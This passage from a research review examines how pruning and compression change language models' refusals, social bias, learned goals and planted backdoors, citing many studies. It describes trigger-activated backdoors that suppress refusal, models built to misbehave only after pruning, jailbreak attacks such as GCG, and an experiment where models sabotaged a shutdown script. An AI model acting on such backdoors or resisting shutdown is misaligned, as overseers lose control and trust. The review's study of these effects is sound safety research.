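SafeStart keeps most of the speed gain because an answer usually has far more than eight tokens. The gain depends on how many requests the GPU handles together. With eight requests, removing about a third of the experts made text generation 15 to 28% faster on the six models timed. With 128 requests, which together need nearly every expert, generation was at most 5% faster on four of those models. Removing experts for large batches would therefore risk weaker refusals for almost no gain in speed. SafeStart kept at least 85% of the speedup with 8 or 32 requests, and the researchers suggest turning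 expert reduction off for larger batches.

SafeStart can fail if a model's compliance is determined after the eighth token. When a prompt dictated the opening words, Ling-lite's harmful responses rose by 12.5 points with SafeStart, compared with 6.8 when it ran fewer experts throughout. When a prompt hid the harmful request among unrelated tasks, Qwen1.5-MoE's harmful responses rose by 5.1 points with SafeStart and fell by 0.2 without it.

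SafeStart works only because the unused experts are still in memory and can be switched back on, so it cannot work after permanent pruning. The same approach might help with activation sparsity in a network that has not been retrained, but Potraghloo and colleagues tested only the removal of experts.

### Reserving part of the network for harmful prompts

Dynamic pruning also keeps all the weights but uses only some of them for each batch of prompts. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) adapts one such method, Probe Pruning, to protect refusal. Probe Pruning runs a small sample of the prompt's tokens a few layers ahead and uses the resulting activations to select which input channels of the next matrices to skip. An input channel is one number in a layer's input, together with the column of weights that multiplies it.

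Patel and colleagues first recorded how active each channel is on harmless and on harmful prompts. When a new prompt arrives, their method turns its channel activity into shares $p_c$ that add up to one. It measures how far these lie from each recorded profile $q$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

Take two channels with shares of 0.7 and 0.3. If the harmful profile is (0.8, 0.2) and the harmless one is (0.4, 0.6), the divergences are 0.03 and 0.18, so the prompt looks more like the harmful ones. The method then keeps the channels that are most active on harmful prompts, which make up 30% of all the channels, and fills the remaining places by ordinary importance. (The inequality printed in the paper seems to have its sign reversed, but the text describes the rule this way.)

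With 30% of the channels pruned in the affected layers, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57% of the test prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts. It refused 38% with ordinary Probe Pruning and 32% when the channels were chosen at random. Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B showed similar gains.

The protection was far from complete. Patel and colleagues scored each pruned model's decisions against the unpruned model's, which they treated as perfectly accurate. On Llama-2, their table gives 74% for the new method and 62% for Probe Pruning, although the text gives 57.5% for Probe Pruning. The recorded profiles came from other prompts in WildJailbreak, so an unfamiliar kind of attack might not trigger the protection.

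### Pruned models that refuse more

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) found in *Pruning for Protection* that light pruning can make a model refuse more often. They used Wanda to prune the attention layers of three 7-billion-parameter models, without further training, and inserted each of 225 harmful tasks into ten jailbreak prompts. LLaMA-2 Chat refused most often with 20% of its attention weights removed, which raised its refusal rate by an average of 8.5% across five categories of harm. With 30% removed, it refused less often than the original. Vicuna improved moderately, and Mistral hardly changed.

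Pruning a fifth of the attention weights is a small change, because attention layers hold only about a third of the weights in LLaMA-2's blocks. The model's MMLU score fell only from 48.3% to 47.5%. Incoherent text can't explain the extra refusals, since the researchers counted irrelevant and inadequate answers as successful jailbreaks.

Their other tests give weaker support. When they put requests from AdvBench, another set of harmful tasks, into the same jailbreak prompts, the original model refused 5,699 of 5,720 and the pruned one refused 5,706. They also tried an automated attack called GCG on ten requests. It succeeded four times against the original model and never against a version with 30% of its weights removed. They report this difference as significant (p = 0.03), but an exact test on such small numbers gives about 0.09, and the attack again succeeded four times when 40% of the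 weights were removed.

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, achieved a much larger effect by choosing weights for their link to harmful answers. They collected harmful and safe responses from the model itself and computed Wanda scores on the response tokens alone. They then ranked the weights by the ratio

$$I=\frac{S_{\text{unsafe}}}{S_{\text{safe}}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Both scores contain the size of the weight, so it nearly cancels. For example, if an input has a norm of 6 during harmful responses and 2 during safe ones, every weight attached to it gets a ratio of about 3, whether the weight is large or small. The method therefore mostly identifies inputs that are more active when the model writes harmful text.

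Si and colleagues removed 10% of the weights from one matrix at a time and recomputed the ratios after each step, until at least 3% of all the weights they considered were gone. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B. General ability is a score out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers.

| | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
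| Original | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| 3% removed in one pass | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| 3% removed step by step | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

The refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. Part of this rise reflects a greater tendency to refuse all kinds of requests, since refusals of harmless requests doubled. Two larger Mistral models gained less safety, but their refusals of harmless requests also increased less. In the 12-billion-parameter model, unsafe answers fell from 24.2% to 4.3%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.7% to 25.3%.

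The first token was important here too. After pruning, the model assigned lower probability to the openings of harmful answers and higher probability to refusal phrases, but it predicted the text of the harmful requests about as well as before.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

A general loss of ability could change refusal in either direction, since a damaged model might no longer recognize a harmful request, or might be unable to write a useful harmful answer. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perplexity*, found clear cases of the second problem. As they pruned LLaMA-2-13B more heavily, automated classifiers rated its text as less toxic. With magnitude pruning, toxicity fell almost to zero because the output was no longer language. Si and colleagues' one-pass result looks similar, since the share of unsafe answers halved while general ability collapsed.

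Potraghloo and colleagues found that removing experts from Qwen1.5-MoE increased harmful compliance, and lost ability doesn't explain the increase. Harmful responses rose by 18.4 points in the version with fewer experts but fell by 8.5 points in the official 4-bit version, which lost more accuracy. Shifting the activations along the refusal direction, without removing any experts, also reproduced most of the rise.

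The choice of weights explains more. Hasan and colleagues and Si and colleagues both pruned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with scores based on Wanda. Hasan and colleagues removed up to 30% of the attention weights and saw almost no change. Si and colleagues removed about 3% of the weights, chosen for their link to harmful text, and nearly eliminated unsafe answers. The two groups used different requests, but the targeted pruning also protected against jailbreaks, cutting the success rate of GCG from 53.2% to 17.5% and that of PAIR, another automated attack, from 54.0% to 21.8%.

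The original model's safety training may also matter. Hasan and colleagues found that the models that refused most often before pruning gained most from it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports that targeted pruning made refusals more common in models with safety training and less common in models without it. The Mistral models in that study were in the second group, which fits poorly with the increase Si and colleagues found, though the attacks differed. Safety before conversion didn't predict what happened when Potraghloo and colleagues removed experts. Moonlight, the least safe of their seven models under that jailbreak, improved, while OLMoE got worse despite starting much safer.

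### Social bias after pruning

A model can refuse harmful requests and still rely on stereotypes. Xu and colleagues found that instruction tuning brought toxicity close to zero but did not reduce social bias. On questions that gave enough information to answer, the bias score was 7.2 for LLaMA-2-13B and 8.4 for an instruction-tuned version. Both scores rose with heavier pruning.

*Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, May 2026) tested models on 12,148 questions from the BBQ benchmark that do not give enough information to choose between two people. A question might mention two colleagues, one aged 24 and one aged 78, and ask which of them forgot a password. The options are the two people and "unknown", which is the right answer. The questions cover age, gender identity, race, religion and social class.

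Each model answered every question five times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. Rath and Maliakkal counted a question as unbiased if the original model never chose the stereotyped answer, and as changed if the pruned model chose it at least once. The table gives their results for Wanda. The last three columns show how often each model chose the stereotyped answer across all questions.

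| Model | Unbiased questions | Changed, 50% sparsity | Changed, 70% sparsity | Stereotyped, dense | Stereotyped, 50% sparsity | Stereotyped, 70% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11,564 | 1.3% | 58.8% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10,393 | 7.9% | 47.8% | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 8,632 | 41.1% | 55.0% | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% |

Mistral's result at 50% sparsity is hard to explain as guessing. A model that picked at random among three options would choose the stereotype a third of the time, but Mistral chose it more than half the time. Its perplexity had risen by only 3.5%, so a developer who checked only perplexity would have seen little sign of a problem. Gemma's perplexity rose by 46.5% at the same sparsity, yet its bias did not change. In Phi, about 8% of the answers that had been unbiased changed, but changes in the other direction offset them,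 and its overall rate of stereotyped answers fell slightly.

The results at 70% sparsity look more like lost ability. Gemma chose the stereotyped answer 33.2% of the time and "unknown" 33.7%, almost exactly what random guessing among three answers would give. The share of changed questions can be high even without any preference for stereotypes. A model that guessed afresh each time would choose the stereotype at least once in five attempts on $1-(2/3)^5=87\%$ of questions. A model that guessed once and repeated its answer would do so on 33%. All three models fall between these two values.

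Some of the comparisons between pruning methods are unreliable because the scores leave out answers that the researchers' program could not read. After random pruning at 70% sparsity, 99.9% of Phi's 60,740 answers were unreadable, which left about 60 usable ones. With Wanda, only 1.5% of Phi's answers were unreadable. When the program found no clear choice, it took the first valid letter in the output, so it may also have counted some meaningless text as an answer.

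Rath and Maliakkal conclude that Wanda harms fairness most because it preserves fluent language at the expense of learned caution. At 50% sparsity, only the results for Mistral support this. On Phi, 32 to 35% of answers in each category were stereotyped after magnitude pruning, compared with 9 to 22% after Wanda. Another possible explanation for the difference between models is how firmly each one chose "unknown" before pruning. Gemma chose it for 93% of answers, Phi for 80% and Mistral for 61%, and pruning changed Gemma least and Mistral most. This fits the finding that uncertain answers flip more easily, but three models are too few to establish the explanation.

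Fairness in mixture-of-experts models also depends on the compression method. In *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression*, Szentmiklossy, Lasby and colleagues (2026) removed or merged experts in Qwen3-30B and ERNIE-4.5-21B, and found that the results depended strongly on the share of safety examples in the calibration data. HC-SMoE, which merges experts, was the least stable method, although *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier studies had favoured merging on tests with fixed answer options. Quantization was generally steadier but still changed the models' behaviour, and setting individual weights to zero could also shift the results substantially. Some of the more heavily pruned models looked more stable on certain fairness benchmarks, although their written answers to the same prompts had moved further from the original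 model's.

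## What it means for a learned goal to survive

Tests of refusal and fairness measure how a model answers particular kinds of request. A learned objective is harder to test, because it may show only in situations unlike those in training. Researchers also disagree about what it takes for a network to have an objective.

### Inner search and outward behaviour

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a demanding definition of a learned goal. It calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible weights. If training produces a network that runs its own search, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer and the objective of its search the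 mesa-objective. Developers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which can be anything that led to good results in training.

For example, a chess network is a mesa-optimizer if it works out the consequences of several moves and picks the most promising one, but not if it has only learned which moves suit which positions, however well it plays.

Behaviour alone therefore can't establish that a network has a mesa-objective. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. Hubinger and colleagues call whatever a system's behaviour appears to optimize its behavioural objective. A learned objective, defined by what a network's choices tend to bring about, is of this weaker kind and doesn't require an internal search.

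Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective in a trivial sense, so the idea is useful only if it predicts choices in new situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on 108 small agents. They trained each agent to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, and most of the agents then trained on a second object. Afterwards, they placed each agent in mazes with two objects, many of them unfamiliar, and gave every object $A$ a score $s_A$ such that

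$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

When $A$ leads by one point, the agent picks it 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, although nothing in training had required such consistency. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second.

### Whether language models have goals

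Language models may be less consistent than these agents. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices between pairs of countries or outcomes from five models. The models chose either without context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Their broad ranking of kinds of outcome was stable across these tasks, but exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region count as much as one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model has a family of stances that depend on context rather than a single fixed system of preferences.

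In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided models' errors into a consistent part and a part that varies between repeated attempts at the same task. The varying part made up a larger share when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. They therefore expect future systems to cause accidents through unpredictable behaviour more often than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

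However, a model's answers may also vary because the question is ambiguous or the model has no preference, as Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They describe an earlier experiment in which models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their tasks, which looked like self-preservation. The sabotage largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority.

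Graham and colleagues then asked models 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and counted incompatible positions. Leading models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Models fine-tuned on narrow data contradicted themselves far more often, and one trained on insecure code described itself as five incompatible characters. The test catches only glaring contradictions, so a good result doesn't prove that a model has stable goals.

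*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further than these studies by arguing that goal-directedness only describes how well a formal model fits a system and is not an objective property of the system. Even on that view, conversion can change what a network tends to do. If those tendencies depend on context, a developer has to compare the original and sparse networks in many contexts, because agreement in one context is weak evidence of agreement in another.

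### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example of two goals that look the same in training. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities outside its training but pursues the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralization.

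"Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward on every training level, so the reward can't favour either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally states the more general point that two objectives can have the same best behaviour in every training situation, even if the best behaviour for one does very poorly by the other's standard in other situations.

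Scores can hide the difference even after the coin has moved, because an agent running to the end often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with standard training got the moved coin on 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it on 55.50%. Better avoidance of hazards could explain the small gap, so the first agent's score doesn't show that it was partly trying to get the coin.

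Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. To test whether the original agent's goal was to move right or to reach the wall at the end, they made the wall passable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The system had therefore learned two different substitutes for the coin. Langosco and colleagues note that none of these results demonstrates an inner search.

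The same ambiguity can arise in a conversion. Suppose a dense network pursues the coin wherever it is, and a developer prunes it, using only levels with the coin at the end for both calibration and testing. The pruned network could run to the right regardless of where the coin is and still match the original on all of those levels.

### The argument for survival

A conversion that changes no output, such as exact copying into experts, keeps every behaviour at that moment, and with it any behavioural objective. Koike-Akino (2026), in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, uses other exact changes to make model files smaller. In a SwiGLU layer, for example, we can double a neuron's up weights and halve its outgoing weights:

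$$\text{Swish}(g\cdot x)\,(2u\cdot x)\,\tfrac{v}{2}=\text{Swish}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)\,v$$

This should also preserve any inner search, because each step of the computation stays the same apart from its scale.

Changes that preserve the output exactly don't save much space, however. In Koike-Akino's work, they saved about 14 kilobytes on a 208-megabyte compressed file, whereas allowing small changes in the output saved up to 43 megabytes. Most conversions to sparse form also change the output, so the argument for survival needs the further step that small changes should leave the network's tendencies largely intact.

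We can measure the change by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' predictions, $\bar D$, in units called nats. Pinsker's inequality limits the average total variation, the share of probability that moves from some tokens to others:

$$\overline{\text{TV}}\le\sqrt{\bar D/2}$$

If the average divergence is 0.01 nats, probabilities can shift by at most 7.1 percentage points on average. If a goal shows in many choices, and the model clearly favours one option in most of them, a shift of this size should leave most of the choices unchanged. One of Koike-Akino's altered models had an average divergence of 0.0019 nats and the same most likely token as the original at 97.3% of positions. Pruning usually changes a model more. Felicio found that pruned models mostly diverged from their originals by more than 0.1 nats, and at 0.1 nats the limit is 22 percentage points.

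### What an average can hide

The weak point of this argument is the average. Divergence is never negative, so if a situation makes up a share $s$ of the test cases, its own average divergence can be as high as

$$D_{\text{situation}}\le\frac{\bar D}{s}$$

With an average of 0.01 nats, a situation that makes up one in 10,000 cases could have a divergence of 0.01/0.0001 = 100 nats.

A network's goal can change with a much smaller average divergence than that. Suppose the dense network always goes for a moved coin and the converted one does so only 1% of the time. The divergence for that choice is ln(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6 nats. If moved coins make up one in 10,000 cases, the change adds only 0.00046 nats to the average, less than a twentieth of the 0.01 observed. A tester would need to draw about 30,000 random cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one moved coin. If the test set contains none,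 the average divergence puts no limit on how the converted network behaves when the coin is moved.

Real compression can also concentrate its effects, though less extremely. Jiang and Jin (2026), in *KVSculpt*, reduced a small Qwen model's store of attention keys and values to 30% of its original size. The divergence averaged 0.057 nats over five texts, but two of the texts accounted for 90% of the total. Felicio found that a few tokens accounted for much of the divergence on school mathematics problems, while the divergence on natural text was more even. On programming text, removing half the weights spread the divergence more evenly than other kinds of compression did. Pruning may therefore conceal fewer extreme changes than the calculation allows, but neither study included situations that reveal a goal.

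### Errors over a long series of actions

Small differences can also accumulate when a network acts repeatedly, because each action affects the next input. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed why this breaks the usual assumption that test cases are independent. Suppose a converted network has a chance $\epsilon$ of making a mistake at each of $H$ steps and can never get back on track. A mistake at step $t$ then spoils that step and all later ones, so for small $\epsilon H$ the expected number of spoiled steps is about

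$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon\,(H-t+1)\approx\frac{\epsilon H^2}{2}$$

When $\epsilon$ is 0.1%, the network loses about 5 steps in a 100-step task and 19 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no imitation method can avoid this quadratic growth.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves a limit on an imitator's loss that doesn't grow with the length of the task, provided that the expert is deterministic and the imitator can match it exactly. A heavily pruned network may not meet the second condition. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that language models make more mistakes when the text they read contains their earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before answering reduced it.

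However, a network can act differently and still have the same goal. If a sparse network misses a jump but then turns back for the coin, its objective has not changed. An agent that pursues a goal can correct its own errors, so comparing single actions may overstate the change in the goal as well as understate it.

### Four hypotheses about a converted network

After conversion, the goal may be intact, weaker, or replaced by a simpler one. The network may also keep the goal but lose the ability to pursue it. Suppose the dense network reliably pursued the coin wherever it was. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts when the coin is no longer at the end.

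| Hypothesis | Coin nearby, easy to reach | Coin behind obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Goal kept | Takes the coin | Takes the coin as often as before |
| Goal weakened | Takes the coin less often | Often leaves the coin, though it can pass such obstacles |
| Simpler goal | Runs past the coin to the end | Passes the obstacles and runs to the end |
| Goal kept, ability lost | Takes the coin | Heads for the coin but gets stuck or dies |

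Conversion might leave a network with a simpler goal than the one it learned. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training tends to favour simple solutions, and they list sparse connections as one source of this bias. Their argument concerns training, so it applies more directly to recovery training than to pruning alone. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) reports that when GPT-2 was distilled into a shallower network, computations that fitted into the fewer layers survived, while longer ones collapsed. By analogy, "go right" might survive a conversion that destroys the steps needed to find a coin. But distillation trains a new network, so this result is only a hint about sparse conversion.

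A lower score alone fits every hypothesis except the first. To separate a weaker goal from lost ability, researchers can use the approach in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the abilities it has. Researchers therefore measure those abilities separately and then check whether the model uses them in a larger task. If a converted agent clears every obstacle when tested on obstacles alone, but doesn't collect the coin when it is behind the same obstacles, its goal has probably weakened or changed. Where the agent goes instead can show which, because a new goal should repeatedly lead it to the same kind of place.

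Langosco and colleagues made a similar distinction mathematically in a small grid world. They compared how well an agent's path fitted the pursuit of some goal with how well it fitted an arbitrary set of moves. The probability of being goal-directed was 99.99% for an agent heading for the wrong place and 7% for one that had lost its way. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

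If a converted network fails even the easiest tasks, its behaviour can't show whether it still has the goal, but its activations may help. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined both in GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through a grid towards a target. Small classifiers trained on the activations, called probes, recovered the approximate positions of the model and its target, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with those positions. If a converted network's failed moves still fit such an internal map, it is more likely to have lost ability than the goal. The map doesn't prove that the network is pursuing the target, however. To test that, researchers would have to change the target's position in the activations and see whether the moves follow.

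## Experiments on planted behaviours and pruned agents

Researchers can't read an ordinary language model's goals from its weights, so they usually can't tell whether a conversion changed those goals. Planting a behaviour avoids this problem because researchers choose the behaviour and so know what to look for. They fine-tune a model to do something specific and unusual, confirm that it does, convert it, and check again. They can also train a control model in the same way without the planted behaviour.

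Many planted behaviours are backdoors, which appear only when the input contains a trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One kind refuses harmful requests but complies when the word "pls" is added. Another answers ordinary questions neutrally but gives strongly negative answers when the trigger is present.

A backdoor may only link one kind of input to one kind of output. A goal should affect behaviour in many situations, and the agent should change its means to suit the circumstances. For example, an agent that pursues a coin tries another route when the first is blocked. A backdoor that survives pruning is evidence that one learned link survived, which shows less than the survival of a goal would.

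The distinction between the two is not sharp, because links can generalize. In one of the models, the planted triggers were phrases for Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the behaviour, in up to 97% of cases.

A narrow response and a broad tendency may also depend on different weights. Fine-tuning on one kind of harmful text can make a model behave badly on unrelated requests. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* describes pruning selected weights before such fine-tuning. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, but it spread much less to other subjects. Testing only the trained response would not have revealed this difference.

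### Backdoors under pruning

Hughes and colleagues expected pruning to remove backdoors before it removed general ability. They reasoned that pre-training spreads general skills over many redundant parts of a network, while a short fine-tuning run might put a backdoor in a small circuit. They pruned every model in five ways: removing attention heads, removing feed-forward layers, deleting the smallest weights across the whole network, deleting the smallest weights within each layer, and deleting weights at random. The sparsity levels were 0, 10, 50 and 90%.

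The table gives the approximate averages they report for two of the planted behaviours.

| Planted behaviour | Pruning | Behaviour appears with trigger | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed refusal | None | 21% | 58% |
| Suppressed refusal | Attention heads, 50% | 10% | 43–45% |
| Suppressed refusal | Feed-forward layers, 50% | 7% | 43–45% |
| Suppressed refusal | Individual weights, 50% | 2% | 30% |
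| Negative sentiment | None | 46% | 58% |
| Negative sentiment | Heads or feed-forward layers, 50% | 26% | 44% |
| Negative sentiment | 90% | 61–81% | 24% |

Removing heads or feed-forward layers cut triggered compliance by half or more, while the models kept about three-quarters of their MMLU score. Hughes and colleagues conclude that suppressed refusal sits in a smaller circuit than general knowledge. But random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and once we subtract that, the models kept only 55 to 61% of their score. They kept 48% of their triggered compliance after losing heads and 33% after losing feed-forward layers, so only the feed-forward result still looks clearly selective.

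Lost ability could explain part of that result too, because a model that can still pick answers on MMLU may no longer be able to write a harmful response. Hughes and colleagues also don't report how often the pruned models complied without the trigger. One unpruned model complied with 45% of harmful requests without it, so pruning may have reduced compliance in general rather than weakened the backdoor.

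Pruning did not selectively remove the planted sentiment. At 50% sparsity, the sentiment shrank about as much as knowledge did. At 90%, it appeared more often than before pruning, although MMLU accuracy had fallen to the level of guessing. The missing figures for untriggered prompts matter even more here, because without them we can't tell whether the backdoor still depended on its trigger or the damaged models wrote negative text regardless. It is also unclear how reliably the judge, another language model, rates broken text. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a planted tendency has gone because the model has become incompetent.

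Some developers plant harmless behaviours, called fingerprints, to recognize copies of their models. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, trained models to structure the conclusions of mathematical or medical answers in particular ways. They detected this fingerprint in all 57 combinations of model and test condition, some of which involved pruning. But detection requires the pattern in only 23 of 100 answers, so a fingerprint could weaken considerably and still be detected. In *EverTracer* (2025), a different fingerprint's success rate fell below 30% under three of four pruning methods, although a statistical signal remained.

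*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) shows that a model can also be prepared so that it behaves well until someone prunes it. If a model comes from an untrusted source, even thorough safety tests of the original can't establish that the pruned version is safe, so whoever prunes it has to test the result.

### A planted preference with matched controls

The experiment that comes closest to testing a planted tendency uses quantization rather than sparsity. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a preference for pandas by training it on number sequences generated by a copy of the model that already had that preference. This method passes on the trait without mentioning it. They trained controls on sequences from a neutral copy. Then they asked each model in 50 ways for its favourite animal and recorded $P$, the average probability of the answer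 "panda".

Compression can change this probability even in a model without the planted preference. Masud and Shefa therefore subtracted the controls' probability under the same compression, and compared the difference with its value before compression:

$$R=\frac{P_{\text{planted}}^{\text{after}}-P_{\text{control}}^{\text{after}}}{P_{\text{planted}}^{\text{before}}-P_{\text{control}}^{\text{before}}}$$

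A value of 1 means the preference kept its strength. The table shows the results for two training runs.

| Format | Controls | Planted preference | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 17.3% | 53.1%, 55.8% | 1 |
| HQQ, 4-bit | 16.9% | 60.9%, 66.9% | 1.23, 1.30 |
| NF4, 4-bit | 18.1% | 27.9%, 29.5% | 0.27, 0.30 |

The two formats moved the preference in opposite directions, even though their rounding errors differed in size by only about 4%. Masud and Shefa then shuffled HQQ's errors within groups of 64 weights. $R$ ranged from 0.22 to 1.58 depending on the shuffle, so the arrangement of the errors mattered and their size could not predict the outcome.

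Pruning also adds an error to each weight it deletes, equal to minus that weight's value. If a preference responds to this error in the same way, one mask could strengthen the preference while another nearly erases it, even if both do equal damage to a layer's output. This is a conjecture until someone repeats the experiment with pruned models.

The weights showed little sign of the change in behaviour. Both formats preserved over 99% of the weight change from fine-tuning, measured along its original direction. Finding the trace of a planted tendency inside a converted network is therefore weak evidence that the network still acts on it.

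The preference was steadier in two more models, which Masud and Shefa trained on text that openly mentions pandas. They stopped training when the preference was about as strong as in the other models, and $R$ stayed between 0.98 and 1.19 under the same formats. These two models had trained for 9 steps instead of 342, which changed their weights less, so the planting method may not be why the preference was steadier. A stated favourite animal is also much simpler than a goal that guides a series of actions.

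### Pruned agents in games and control tasks

Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to earn more reward, come closer to having goals that we can observe. Early work on pruning them mostly asked how small they could get. Ivanov, Larionov and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Compression for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, trained agents on six simulated control tasks and four Atari games. They pruned the smallest weights between 20% and 80% of the way through training, on the schedule

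$$s=s_{\text{final}}\left(1-(1-p)^3\right)$$

where $p$ is the fraction of the pruning period that has passed. Halfway through that period, the network already has 87.5% of its final sparsity, which leaves plenty of time to adapt.

Most of the control agents lost no reward at 98% sparsity, even with the remaining weights rounded to eight bits. Agents trained on HalfCheetah, a task in which a two-legged figure learns to run, tolerated only 80% sparsity. The simpler of two network designs for Atari tolerated 80% on every game and 95% on two of them. *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network* (2024) describes agents that did better with gradual pruning than without it.

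These agents became sparse during training, so there was no finished dense agent whose goal could survive or change. The reward also can't show which goal they learned, as with the coin at the end of the level.

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, studied agents whose observations an adversary slightly distorts. They prove an upper limit on how much reward the distortion can cost. In simplified form, it is

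$$\text{loss}\le K\,\varepsilon\prod_{\ell}\lVert W_\ell\rVert$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest allowed distortion, $\lVert W_\ell\rVert$ measures the size of the weights in layer $\ell$, and $K$ collects the other constants. Setting weights to zero can't increase any of these sizes, so pruning can't raise the limit.

The title overstates the theorem, because the loss can rise while the theorem's upper bound on it falls. Suppose two neurons each pass on a positive input $x$, and the output is $x-0.9x=0.1x$. Deleting the weight of −0.9 changes the output to $x$, so a distortion of the input now affects the output ten times as much. Yet the product of the two layers' weight norms falls from 1.90 to 1.41.

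Moderate sparsity did help when agents were pruned during training. The best balance between normal reward and reward under attack came at 30 to 50% sparsity for two walking and hopping tasks and at 50 to 70% for HalfCheetah. At these levels, reward under attack was 1.1 to 1.6 times that of the dense agent. Pedley and colleagues chose the levels using the same rewards, which probably inflates the gains somewhat.

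This kind of robustness doesn't imply that a goal has survived. An agent that ignores the coin's position is hard to mislead about it, so an agent could become less sensitive to observations while losing a goal that depends on them.

In *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) pruned trained agents and examined more than their reward. Their agents always choose the same action in the same state, so in a small simulated world a program can list every state that an agent may reach and calculate the exact probability of an event. This includes rare situations that a random sample of test cases may miss.

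In a taxi game, Gross and Spieker calculated the probability that the agent would finish two jobs, and the probability that it would pick up a passenger before visiting a petrol station. The order of events can show how an agent uses its abilities, which a total reward may hide. In another game, cutting the connections from one position input lowered the probability of avoiding collisions from 68% to 25%. But Gross and Spieker did not compare rival goals, and their method works only in worlds small enough for every state to be listed.

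### Pruned robot policies

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Most start from a trained language model, and developers prune them after training so they fit on a robot's own computer. In *Don't Run with Scissors*, Jabbour, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied the 2:4 pattern to two such models without retraining them.

| Model | Pruning | Task success | Unsafe episodes |
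|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, handling objects | None | 85.2% | 33.4% |
| OpenVLA, handling objects | Magnitude | 0% | 46.4% |
| OpenVLA, handling objects | Wanda | 0% | 51.6% |
| NaVILA, finding a place | None | 43.0% | 23.0% |
| NaVILA, finding a place | Magnitude | 0% | 100% |
| NaVILA, finding a place | Wanda | 0% | 46.0% |

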